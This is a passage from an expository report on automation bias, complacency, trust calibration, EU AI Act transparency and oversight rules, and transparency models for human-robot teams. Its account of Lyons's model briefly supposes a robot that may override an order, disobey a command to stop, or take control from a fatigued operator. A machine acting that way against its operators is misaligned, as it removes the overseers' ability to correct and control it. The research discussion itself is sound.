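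Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that complacency and automation bias have a common basis in attention. In their account, an operator with several tasks to do at once gives more attention to the manual ones because the automated one seems to be going well. As long as the automation works, not checking it causes no harm, so the operator learns that checking is unnecessary, a process sometimes called "learned carelessness". When the automation fails, the operator is looking elsewhere or no longer looking carefully. With a monitoring system the result is a missed failure, and with a decision aid it can be an omission or a commission error.

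This explains several findings. Complacency appears mostly when people have manual and automated tasks at the same time. It decreases sharply when the automation's reliability varies over time, presumably because the operator keeps getting reasons to look. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices are susceptible and that practice alone does not remove the problem, as one would expect if experience with a reliable system teaches people not to look.

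Attention does not explain everything, however. A person can make a commission error in at least three ways:

- by failing to look at the evidence that contradicts the advice
- by looking at it without taking it in, as drivers sometimes look at a motorcycle and pull out in front of it
- by taking it in and deciding that the machine is more likely to be right

The third failure is one of judgement or trust, not of attention in the ordinary sense. These differences matter for display design. An extra panel explaining the advice can't help an operator who never looks at it. An operator who looks but doesn't take in the information may need the contradiction to stand out. An operator who sees the contradiction but trusts the machine anyway needs a reason to doubt it in this case, such as an alert that it has lost one of its sensors.

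Alberdi et al. (2009) make a related complaint about the term "over-reliance". They argue that it can misrepresent the causes of these errors and so lead to ineffective remedies, because organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. Their own work on computer alerts in health care focused on omission errors.

### Four combinations of system and operator

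Transparency is a property of the system or its display, whereas automation bias is a tendency in how a person uses the system. Researchers therefore have to watch someone use the system, preferably when it is wrong, to show that automation bias is present. Either can occur without the other, and experiments have produced examples of both together, each alone, and neither.

The monitoring aid in Skitka's experiment was opaque because it displayed instructions without reasons or any indication of how likely the instructions were to be correct. The students who followed all six wrong instructions were biased operators of an opaque system. The one student who followed none had the same display, but seems to have treated the aid's messages as prompts to check the gauges, which were always right. An opaque system can thus work well with an unbiased operator if the operator has another source of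 evidence and time to consult it.

Tatasciore and colleagues used a much more transparent aid, in a task like the uncrewed-vehicle one above. It recommended one of two vehicles and was right 80% of the time. The more detailed of its two screens had bar graphs showing how it had scored each vehicle's fuel consumption, travel time and risk of discovery, and which route conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had overlooked rain, for instance, a rain symbol would appear on the map but not on the graph.

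Two operators could use this screen differently. The first sees that the recommended vehicle has the shorter bars, which mean better scores, and accepts the advice without comparing the graph with the map. The system is transparent, but this operator is still biased because they use the displayed reasons as another shortcut. The second operator notices the missing symbol, accounts for the effect of the rain and chooses the other vehicle. This is the fourth combination, a transparent system with an unbiased operator.

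An unbiased operator sometimes accepts advice even when something looks wrong. On some missions, Tatasciore and colleagues had the aid make a mistake too small to change the right answer, so an operator who rejected the advice on noticing the mistake would have chosen the worse vehicle.

Tatasciore and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people given more transparency were more inclined to agree with the system's advice, while rejecting wrong advice no more often, or even less often. Transparency can still influence automation bias, and much of the research on transparency is about how it does so. But a designer who has made a system transparent has not shown that people will use it carefully, and a manager can't infer from an operator's carelessness that the display was at fault.

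### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers transparency and automation bias in separate articles. Both articles apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is anyone who uses the system professionally, usually an organisation such as a bank or hospital. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may fail, among other things.

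Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under paragraph 4(b), the overseers must be enabled to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The paragraph mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which are decision aids as this report uses the term.

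Transparency and oversight partly overlap. Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly, which a transparent display would help them do. It goes further by requiring that they be able to disregard the output or stop the system. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), which examined twelve articles on the subject, makes the same distinction. It treats transparency as part of interface design and oversight as a further step, because oversight requires the authority and ability to intervene.

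Paragraph 4(b) requires only awareness of the bias, and the evidence suggests that awareness may offer modest protection. Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after training about the bias but missed as many unannounced events as before. The physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was flawed.

Under the Act as adopted, both articles were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into products such as medical devices or machinery a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

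### When rarely checking is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that much of the research on complacency had not shown that anyone was complacent. If a system rarely fails, a sensible operator with other work to do will seldom check it, and so will miss some failures. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The aviation safety site SKYbrary explains that researchers must therefore show that operators checked less often than was optimal, not just that they missed a signal, before calling them complacent.

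A small calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates the point. Suppose that a ship's autopilot begins to drift off course without warning once every 100 hours on average, and continues until the officer checks the heading. Each check costs one unit, because it takes attention away from the lookout, and each hour of unnoticed drift costs 200 units. If the officer checks every T hours, a drift lasts T/2 hours on average before the next check. The average cost per hour is then

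1/T + (1/100) × 200 × T/2 = 1/T + T

which is lowest when T = 1. The officer should check once an hour.

If engineers made the autopilot a hundred times more reliable, so that it drifted once in 10,000 hours, the cost per hour would become 1/T + T/100, and the best interval between checks would be ten hours. An officer who kept checking every hour would incur about five times the minimum cost (1.01 units an hour instead of 0.2). But if a drift began just after a check, an officer following the best schedule would not notice it for almost ten hours, which would look like complacency to an investigator.

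With the same figures, an officer who checks only every forty hours incurs about twice the minimum loss, and so is complacent. The best interval depends on the stakes as much as on the reliability. If the ship is near rocks and an hour of drift means a loss of 20,000 units, the best interval for the improved autopilot is one hour again.

In practice, it is hard to say how much a glance at the heading takes away from other tasks or how likely a failure is, so the optimal rate of checking is often unknown. This makes it easy to blame "complacency" after an accident. Aerossurance describes an analysis by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch in which "complacency and over familiarity" was a factor in 75% of accidents and incidents involving track workers. A label that applies to so many cases does little to explain why these workers had accidents on a particular day, after behaving the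 same way without harm on many earlier days.

Some researchers have tried to calculate the optimal monitoring strategy for an experiment. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to the ways people can divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Applied to earlier data, the model indicated that participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it in a more costly way, which supports the claim that they were complacent. But the optimal strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the autopilot example it changes from one hour to ten. Whether an operator is judged complacent can therefore depend on which costs the researcher puts into the model.

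The effort of checking influences what people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. This fits Moray and Inagaki's view that operators weigh the effort of checking, but laziness would explain it equally well. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors. Effort alone wouldn't predict this, though these participants may simply have expected the AI to be right more often.

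The same objection applies to automation bias. Someone who accepts every suggestion from an aid that is right 95% of the time will make every possible commission error, but may still do better than they would alone. So counting these errors isn't enough to show bias. Researchers also need to know how often people accept good advice, and how well they tell it from bad advice, apart from any general tendency to agree.

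Skitka's experiment partly answers Moray and Inagaki. If students with the aid had sensibly saved effort by watching the gauges less, they should have tracked the target better with the joystick or found the session easier. But Skitka found no significant difference between the groups in tracking, perceived difficulty or reported effort, even though the students without the aid watched all the gauges themselves and missed almost none of the six critical events. This suggests that the aided students checked too little, although a study of this size could have missed a small difference, and the students had little to lose by making mistakes.

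Disclosing the aid's reliability might not have corrected this behaviour. The participants believed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, but it was right more often than that, so seeing the true figure would have given them a reason to check even less.

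## Why disclosure should correct misplaced reliance, and how to test it

The case for transparent displays rests on an argument that researchers seldom write out in full. It has five premises:

1. Operators rely on automation wrongly because they can't tell when it is mistaken.
2. The information on the display differs between correct and incorrect output.
3. Operators pay attention to this information.
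4. They use it to tell correct output from incorrect output, and don't merely agree more often.
5. The gain is worth the extra time and effort.

If all five are true, disclosure will reduce misuse and disuse, but an otherwise good display can fail if any one of them is false.

### Trust that matches the machine

The theory behind premise 1 comes mostly from Lee and See. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, what operators see and hear about a system shapes their beliefs about it, and these beliefs produce trust. Trust contributes to an intention to rely on the system, which the operator acts on unless something prevents it, such as a lack of time. A display can influence the first step by changing what the operator believes.

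Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Too much trust is likely to lead to misuse, and too little to disuse. Trust can also be right on average but wrong in particular conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision-avoidance aid is right 95% of the time in open water and 55% of the time in a crowded strait, and that it makes half of its suggestions in each. An officer who assumes it is right 75% of the time everywhere has the correct average, but trusts it too much in the strait and too little in open water. Lee and See call this a lack of specificity, because the officer's trust does not change with the system's ability. They also describe poor resolution, in which trust does change with ability but far too little, as it would if the officer lowered the estimate only to 70% in the strait.

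Some experiments that Lee and See review suggest that unpredictable errors trouble operators more than predictable ones. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they already knew about the fault.

People who can't judge advice may fall back on a rule of thumb. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship with advice from an aid that was right 87% of the time. The students followed 71% of the advice overall. They had learned to turn right and pass behind the other ship, and they accepted 89% of the aid's suggestions to do so, but only 63% of its suggestions to turn left. Rejecting the advice in favour of the rule made them pass much closer to the other ship.

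### The weak link between trust and reliance

The main difficulty with this theory is that people's trust in an automated system is often only weakly related to how much they rely on it. In a doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected 25 correlations between trust and reliance. They ranged from −.23 to .71 and averaged about .15. Squaring this average gives about .02, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, likewise found a low average correlation. They also found that, in experiments that varied the automation's reliability, increasing it raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

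Trust is only one influence on whether operators rely on automation. Lee and See list others, including workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the automation on, and operators' confidence in their own ability. In one experiment they cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system modelled on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well as they did.

Pharmer and colleagues point out that harder problems may make operators rely on an aid more, because they doubt themselves, but also trust it less, because it makes more errors. In their second experiment, they expected students to rely on the aid more when the problems were harder, but the students relied on it less, apparently because they had lost trust in it.

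The average correlation of .15 is weaker evidence against Lee and See than it looks, because it compares different people, who may use a rating scale differently, and doesn't measure what happens when one person's trust changes. The samples were also uneven, and the highest correlation, .71, came from six people. Lee and See report that a model of how operators' trust changed over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance, although some of this fit may reflect people's tendency to carry on as before. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust shapes reliance only if operators have a clear choice and relying on the automation involves some risk. If so, experiments in which students have nothing to lose will understate the link between trust and reliance.

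A rise in trust ratings is poor evidence that a display has improved reliance. Disclosure can also improve reliance without changing trust. For example, an officer who sees that the aid has overlooked a ferry can reject the turn it recommends without changing how much they trust the aid in general.

A more serious problem for premise 1 is that people may know the automation makes mistakes and still rely on it wrongly, as many of the students in Skitka's study did. More information about the automation does not help people who handed over the task to avoid thinking about it.

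### Information that separates good advice from bad

Lee and See divide the information that can support trust into performance (what the automation does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). All three can improve an operator's general understanding of a system, but a display can correct reliance case by case only if it looks different when the advice is wrong than when it is right.

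A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose an aid is right in 75 of 100 cases, and a warning about doubtful sensor data appears in 60% of the cases where it is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. The warning then appears in 22.5 cases on average, and the aid is right in 7.5 of them, or one in three. When there is no warning, the aid is right 87% of the time. If there are only two options, an operator who rejects the advice when the warning appears and accepts it otherwise chooses correctly in 82.5 of 100 cases. If the warning appeared equally often whether the aid was right or wrong, the aid would be right 75% of the time with or without it, and the warning would be useless however clearly the screen displayed it.

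However, the displayed reasons often come from the same process that produced the advice. If an aid has not detected a fishing boat, its explanation will omit the boat too and be consistent with the bad suggestion. The operator can discover the mistake only by comparing the explanation with something else, such as the radar or the view from the window. Designers can partly address this problem by placing the aid's inputs beside independent evidence. The problem is harder to address when the displayed reasons do not reflect how the aid reached its advice, because the operator may then be checking the wrong thing.

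In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that many decisions have no correct answer against which to judge the advice. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The advice was correct about which path was shorter, but the hiker may have needed to ask which was safer, or whether to wait.

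In their view, trust calibration assumes that someone can establish whether an output is correct, that the standard of correctness stays the same, and that everyone already knows the goals and options. They accept it for well-defined problems but think researchers have applied it to others, such as personal or legal advice, without checking these assumptions. This objection limits the argument for disclosure but does not refute it. Researchers can determine whether a turn would have kept two ships a mile apart, but there may be no correct answer to whether someone should change careers. An experiment that marks one career choice as correct therefore tests a simpler problem than the one the person faces.

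### Looking where it pays

Premise 3 draws on theories of supervisory monitoring, which describe how people divide their attention among more instruments than they can watch at once. The engineer John Senders began this work with an idea from signal processing. To reconstruct a varying signal from separate readings, one must sample it at a rate at least twice its highest frequency. A person watching a dial whose pointer swings up to W times a second should therefore glance at it about 2W times a second.

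In an experiment published in 1964, Senders had five students watch four dials and press a key when a pointer crossed a threshold. They looked more often at the faster dials, at a rate of about 0.05 + 2.44W glances a second, which is not far from the theory's 2W. With six dials, people still looked more often at the faster ones, but the differences were too small, with a rate of about 0.18 + 0.61W. The fastest pointer (W = 0.48) required 0.96 glances a second but got about 0.47, while the slowest (W = 0.03) required 0.06 and got about 0.20.

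Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual sampling processes revisited*, repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and got results close to those of Senders. The students looked at the dials at irregular intervals, and the chance of a glance depended on where a pointer was and how fast it was moving. They came closer to the theoretical rates when the fast dials were in the middle of the display, where looking at them took less eye movement.

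Unlike instruments on a real bridge, the dials in these experiments were all equally important. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues therefore developed a model called SEEV, after its four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. People are more likely to look at something if it stands out, if they expect to find something new there, and if missing it would matter. They are less likely to look if doing so takes effort. Wickens and Sebok report a correlation of 0.85 between where the model predicted pilots would look in a simulated 747 cockpit and where they did look.

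*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the experiment with uncrewed vehicles described earlier, applies this reasoning to displays that explain advice. Reading the explanation has a cost, so a sensible operator will read it when the expected benefit is greater, which is when

p × q × L > e

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that reading the explanation reveals the error, L is the loss this would prevent and e is the effort of reading. Participants who saw the aid's confidence learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. Suppose, with invented values for the rest, that q is 0.5, L is 10 and e is 1. For a "somewhat confident" suggestion, the benefit is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2, so the explanation is worth reading. For a "highly confident" one, it is only 0.5, so it isn't. Confidence information could thus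 direct people to the explanation when they need it most.

The best objection to premise 3 comes from the same formula. With these values, reading the explanations stops being worthwhile once the aid is right more than 80% of the time. As with the autopilot that seldom drifts, operators have less reason to check a more accurate aid, and so less reason to look at the display meant to expose its remaining errors. If they sensibly skip the explanations of an aid that is right 90% of the time, the display will not help them catch the ten wrong suggestions in every hundred.

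Some evidence suggests that trust reduces visual monitoring. Patton found an average correlation of −.31 between the two, but it comes from only two studies, with 35 and 6 participants. The competing tasks that encourage complacency have a clearer effect. According to Lee and See, people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all of its failures.

Designers can change the other terms. If a simple layout cut the effort of reading from 1 to 0.4, reading would be worthwhile even for the 90% aid. Designers can also make a discrepancy flash, so that operators can notice it without deciding to look. Changing the work itself may help too. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes were then substantially better at detecting the automation's failures.

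### Discriminating or merely agreeing

Reading an explanation may make an operator more willing to accept the advice, whether or not the advice is right. This is consistent with Lee and See's theory, in which people form trust partly by reasoning about a system, partly by comparing it with things they already know, and partly by feeling. An operator can use the explanation to find an error only by considering its content.

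Their review gives examples of each kind of response. In a detection task, participants gave more weight to reliable sources when the display's brightness showed how reliable each source was, which is what premise 4 requires. But pilots followed an aid's advice blindly more often when the advice came with detailed pictures. In a survey of over 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on details such as a street address and photographs of the organisation, which have little to do with whether the site's content is correct.

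Explanations may be especially prone to this problem because many are one-sided. An aid that lists the advantages of its suggested turn can usually list some even when the turn is bad. Since most of its suggestions are good, an operator who checks the reasons will find that most hold up, and may come to treat the presence of reasons as a sign that a suggestion is correct. This could explain why transparency increased agreement but not the rejection of wrong advice in the experiments mentioned earlier.

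Pharmer and colleagues conclude from research on diagnostic aids that people rely on reliable automation less than they should. A display that merely makes people agree with it more often could therefore improve their decisions on average. Whether such a display is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to follow wrong advice than to reject right advice.

### Time and effort

Premise 5 depends mostly on whether an explanation prevents more harm than it causes. An explanation that prevents a few bad turns does more harm than good if it takes so long to read that the officer misses another ship. Lee and See warn that designers must adapt the amount of information to the time available, which is often short. After the aid made its recommendation, the students in Pharmer and colleagues' experiments had eight seconds to stop the simulation and choose a manoeuvre. Participants in *Transparency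 improves the accuracy of automation use* had 25 seconds for each mission.

More information may not take more time to use. A graph that shows how the aid adjusted a vehicle's travel time for rain may save the operator from doing the calculation. But that experiment timed only correct decisions, so it would miss any extra time people spent reading before they made a wrong one. Participants also had no second task that the reading could distract them from. A fairer test would include one and measure how well they did it.

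Disclosure can also mean giving up some capability, because the most capable algorithm may be the hardest to explain. Lee and See think a simpler, less capable one could sometimes be the better choice, if operators would rely on it more sensibly. Designers who choose the simpler algorithm should subtract the lost reliability from the benefit of the display.

### Measuring discrimination and bias

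Researchers usually test premise 4 by giving people a series of recommendations, some of them wrong, and recording which ones they accept. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct advice that a person accepts. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The correct rejection rate, the share of wrong advice that the person rejects, is therefore 1 − F.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, combines these rates into two measures:

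d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives a person an impression of how sound it is, and that the person accepts it if it seems sounder than some threshold. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct recommendations and one for wrong ones, and the correct ones tend to seem sounder. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and it is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. Response bias, c, indicates where the threshold lies. It is negative for someone who leans towards accepting recommendations and positive for someone who leans towards rejecting them.

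*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends these measures because an overall score can hide a change in bias. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the same theory to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

Readers need to check what a study counts as a hit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, counts correcting an error as a hit and changing a true statement as a false alarm. Counting acceptance of a true statement as a hit and acceptance of an error as a false alarm would give the same d′ but reverse the sign of c.

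*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the rates in a model of people who form their own judgement first, so its hit rate covers only correct advice that contradicts that judgement. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone and adopts 40% of the correct advice that contradicts them. Their hit rate is 0.40 under this definition. If the hit rate instead covered all the correct advice that the person ends up agreeing with, it would be 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.82, assuming the person's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's.

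### A worked example

In an invented example, operators make 100 decisions, each between two options, with an aid that is right 75 times. With the existing screen, they accept 80% of the correct advice and reject 60% of the wrong advice, so they decide correctly in 60 + 15 = 75 cases. The designers test two new displays, A and B.

| | Existing screen | Display A | Display B | Always agreeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
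| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Right decisions | 75 | 84 | 80 | 75 |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.66 | 1.68 | see below |
| c | −0.29 | −0.58 | 0.00 | see below |
| Right advice rejected | 15 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Cost if accepting wrong advice is five times as bad | 65 | 56 | 40 | 125 |

Display A produces the most correct decisions. Its d′ is almost the same as display B's, so people distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones about equally well with either. But with display A they still accept ten wrong recommendations, as many as with the existing screen, while with display B they accept only five.

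Which display is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If rejecting right advice does one unit of harm and accepting wrong advice does k units, the total harm is 6 + 10k for display A and 15 + 5k for display B, which are equal when k = 1.8. If the two errors are equally harmful, A is better, with a total of 16 against 20. If accepting wrong advice is five times as harmful, because it risks a collision whereas rejecting right advice only causes a detour, B is better, with a total of 40 against 56.

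Someone who accepts everything without looking also makes 75 right decisions, as many as the operators with the existing screen. An experimenter who reported only this number could not distinguish careful operators from people who accept everything. When errors are weighted five to one, accepting everything gives an error total of 125, almost twice the operators' 65.

The number of right decisions can rise even when discrimination doesn't improve. Suppose a third display only made operators more willing to accept advice, raising their hit rate to 0.92 while d′ stayed at 1.09. They would then accept 62% of the wrong advice, up from 40%, but would still make about 78 right decisions, three more than before, because most of the advice is right. If accepting wrong advice counts five times as much as rejecting right advice, however, the weighted error total would rise from 65 to about 84.

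Display A is different from this, because it does improve discrimination, but its users spend the whole improvement on accepting more good advice. They could spend it differently. If the aid is wrong in a share w of cases, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is at

c = ln[k × w / (1 − w)] / d′

For display A, this gives a threshold of −0.66 when the errors are equally bad, close to the operators' actual −0.58, and +0.31 when accepting wrong advice is five times as bad. Operators who raised their threshold to +0.31 would accept only 70% of the right advice but also only 13% of the wrong advice, for a total loss of about 39 units instead of 56. So if an experiment finds results like display A's, teaching operators about the stakes might help as much as designing another display, provided they can become more sceptical without getting worse at telling right advice from wrong.

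The formulas cannot be used when someone accepts all of the correct advice or all of the wrong advice, because z(1) is infinite, so researchers adjust such rates slightly. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases of that kind, while *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* adds half a case to every count. With 75 correct and 25 wrong recommendations, either adjustment gives someone who accepts everything a d′ of about 0.4, although this person does not distinguish correct from wrong advice at all. A display that leads a few participants to accept everything could therefore change the average d′ through the adjustment alone, which is another reason to look at the correct rejection rate itself.

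That rate is also the hardest to measure, because good aids make few mistakes. If a person has a 60% chance of rejecting each of 25 wrong recommendations, the observed rate will typically vary by about ten percentage points through chance alone. With an 80% chance of accepting each of 75 correct recommendations, it will typically vary by less than five points. An experiment can therefore detect a small gain in accepted good advice but miss an equally large gain in rejected bad advice, unless it has many participants or uses an aid that is wrong more often than most employers would tolerate.

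## Models of what an operator should be shown

A collision-avoidance aid could display hundreds of facts about itself, but an officer with a ferry ahead has time to read only a few. Several research groups have proposed models to help designers choose which facts to show. *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) compares four. The best known is the SAT model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. According to Skraaning and colleagues, the model dominated human factors research on transparency for more than five years.

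### The three levels of the SAT model

The "agent" in the model's name is a robot or program that senses its surroundings and pursues goals with some independence. The model sorts what the agent should show its operator into three levels:

- Level 1 is what the agent is doing and trying to achieve: its current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 is why it is doing this: its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account.
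- Level 3 is what it expects to happen: the predicted results, the chance of success and the uncertainty in these predictions.

The levels come from perception, comprehension and projection in Endsley's theory of situation awareness. Chen and colleagues asked what would give a person the same three kinds of awareness of a machine. They also drew on Lee and See's purpose, process and performance, and on a computer science scheme that describes an agent by its beliefs, its desires (the goals it could pursue) and its intentions (the goals it has committed to).

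*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a display, based on the model, for the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries an infantry squad's supplies to a rally point. Level 1 shows the mule's position, goal, detected hazards, remaining resources and its estimate of what the soldiers around it are doing. Level 2 adds an icon for the mule's main "motivator", such as saving time, so that if the mule suddenly leaves its route, the soldiers can see why.

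Level 3 adds the predicted arrival time and the detour's predicted use of resources. One red block stands for low use, two for moderate use and three for severe use. A solid block beside a faint one means that the mule predicts low use but that moderate use is possible. If the mule's estimate of a hazard's location is uncertain, the hazard's icon has a larger and fainter area around it.

Endsley's levels build on each other, since nobody can predict what an aircraft will do without first noticing it. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as independent. They suggest that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this.

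### Two-way transparency

The original model covers only what the agent shows the operator. A soldier who learns that the mule left the road to save time may know that the squad is no longer in a hurry, but the model provides no way for the soldier to tell the mule. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues therefore extended the model in 2018 so that the operator and the agent both communicate their goals, reasoning and predictions. The agent also shows how it understands the operator's tasks and their joint tasks. The operator can then correct the agent at any of the three levels. For example, if an agent explains that its plan respects constraints x, y and z, an operator with new intelligence can tell it to ignore z.

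They call the result the Dynamic SAT model because a change at one level affects the others. Their example is a driverless vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. When an obstruction blocks its way to the tree, the vehicle updates its predicted arrival time. Later it gets stuck in mud, detects that its progress no longer matches its prediction, and adopts the new goal of getting out. This goal brings new constraints and predictions. A display that showed the new goal beside the old prediction would mislead the operator.

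Parts of this already existed in 2018. The mule's display included its assessment of what the squad was doing. IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project on managing teams of uncrewed vehicles, had planning software that let operators revise a plan's constraints and ask for the rationale behind it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues considered a chat box, but thought it would require either extensive training or an agent that could read ordinary language well, as today's language models can.

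They left the two-way model for future studies to test. They hoped it would reduce bias, and cited an experiment by Smith, McCoy and Layton with a flight-planning aid, in which 36% of the participants who saw the aid's poor recommendation before exploring the problem themselves chose it. But this result is about the timing of advice, so it mainly supports letting people look at the problem first. Two-way communication could also make some errors harder to catch. An agent that adopts its operator's mistaken view of the situation will give advice that agrees with the operator, who may take the agreement as confirmation.

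### Lyons's model and coactive design

The idea that a machine should show its understanding of the human is older than the extended SAT model. Joseph Lyons published a model of transparency between people and robots in 2013, a year before the original SAT report. According to Bhaskara, four of the model's parts cover what the robot conveys about itself and the world, and two cover what it conveys about the human.

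| Part of Lyons's model | What the operator learns | Nearest part of the SAT model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Why the robot exists and how it pursues its purpose, including whether it may override an order | Level 1, in part |
| Task | Its current goal, its progress, what it can do and how often it errs | Levels 1 and 3 |
| Analysis | How it reaches its decisions | Level 2 |
| Environment | What it senses around it, such as threats and time limits | Level 1, in the mule's display |
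| Teamwork | Who is responsible for which task, and how independently the robot is working | The 2018 extension |
| Human state | Whether the robot judges the operator to be tired, distressed or overloaded | None |

Lyons's account of intent covers more than the system's current goal. A soldier may know that a robotic mule is heading for the rally point and still be shocked when it disobeys a command to stop. Lyons wanted operators to know beforehand that this could happen, and when and why.

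The part on analysis also helps operators judge when to distrust a robot. Suppose a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors, and its operator learns from a source independent of the robot that an enemy has tampered with those sensors. An operator who knows how the robot combines its data has a reason to distrust its results and take over, but one who sees only a marked location wouldn't know that the tampering affects them.

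The human-state part is the most ambitious. A robot that detects fatigue could alert the operator, recommend that the robot work more independently, or take control if the operator's condition threatens safety. Its judgement of the operator can also be wrong, so the operator should at least be able to see that judgement before the robot acts on it.

In coactive design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out in 2014, designers start from the work rather than the display. They go through a joint task and ask how the person and the robot depend on each other at each step. Chen's slides *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) summarise the approach as observability, predictability and directability. Each partner should be able to see what matters about the other, and to predict and influence what the other will do.

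The SAT model's three levels serve the first two of these aims. Directability depends on controls, which the original model does not cover, even though Woods and Sarter had already warned about operators who can see what the automation is doing but cannot redirect it. Coactive design avoids this problem by designing the display and controls together. It is less helpful to a designer who wants a list of items to display, because the list depends on the task.

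### Tests of awareness and of decisions

The Army programme tested the SAT model in several simulations. Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues reported an experiment with the robotic mule in 2016. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the mule on its display. Each used four versions of the display, in varying order: Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty information, and all three with it. When the mule met an obstacle, the simulation paused and the experimenters asked participants what the mule was doing, why, and what would happen next.

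Participants answered questions about the mule's reasons and its future state better with all three levels than with only the first two. The effects were small, with the choice of display accounting for 6% or 7% of the variation in scores (η² = .061 and .066). (Skraaning and colleagues also call them small, but misprint the values as 0.6–0.7.) Participants also trusted the mule most with the three-level display. Also showing uncertainty improved neither awareness nor trust, and workload was about the same with all four versions.

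The results fit the model less well than these gains suggest. Adding the mule's motivator (Level 2) to the Level 1 display did not significantly raise scores on questions about the mule's reasons, though it should have if each SAT level supports the matching level of awareness. Those scores rose only when the display also showed predictions. Perhaps people inferred the mule's reasons from the predictions, which would make the levels less separate than Chen and colleagues supposed.

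Participants in that experiment did not have to accept or reject any advice, so it didn't test whether the display would have helped them catch a mistake. Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested this with students who defended a simulated base using a team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed two plans and recommended Plan A, and the student either accepted it or chose Plan B. To decide, the student had to consider the commander's intent, short intelligence messages, and the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles.

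The simplest display showed only the plans. A second version added the agent's reasons, in text and in a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges showed how much each factor mattered. A third also showed the agent's uncertainty, through statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" and through transparent wedges and vehicle icons.

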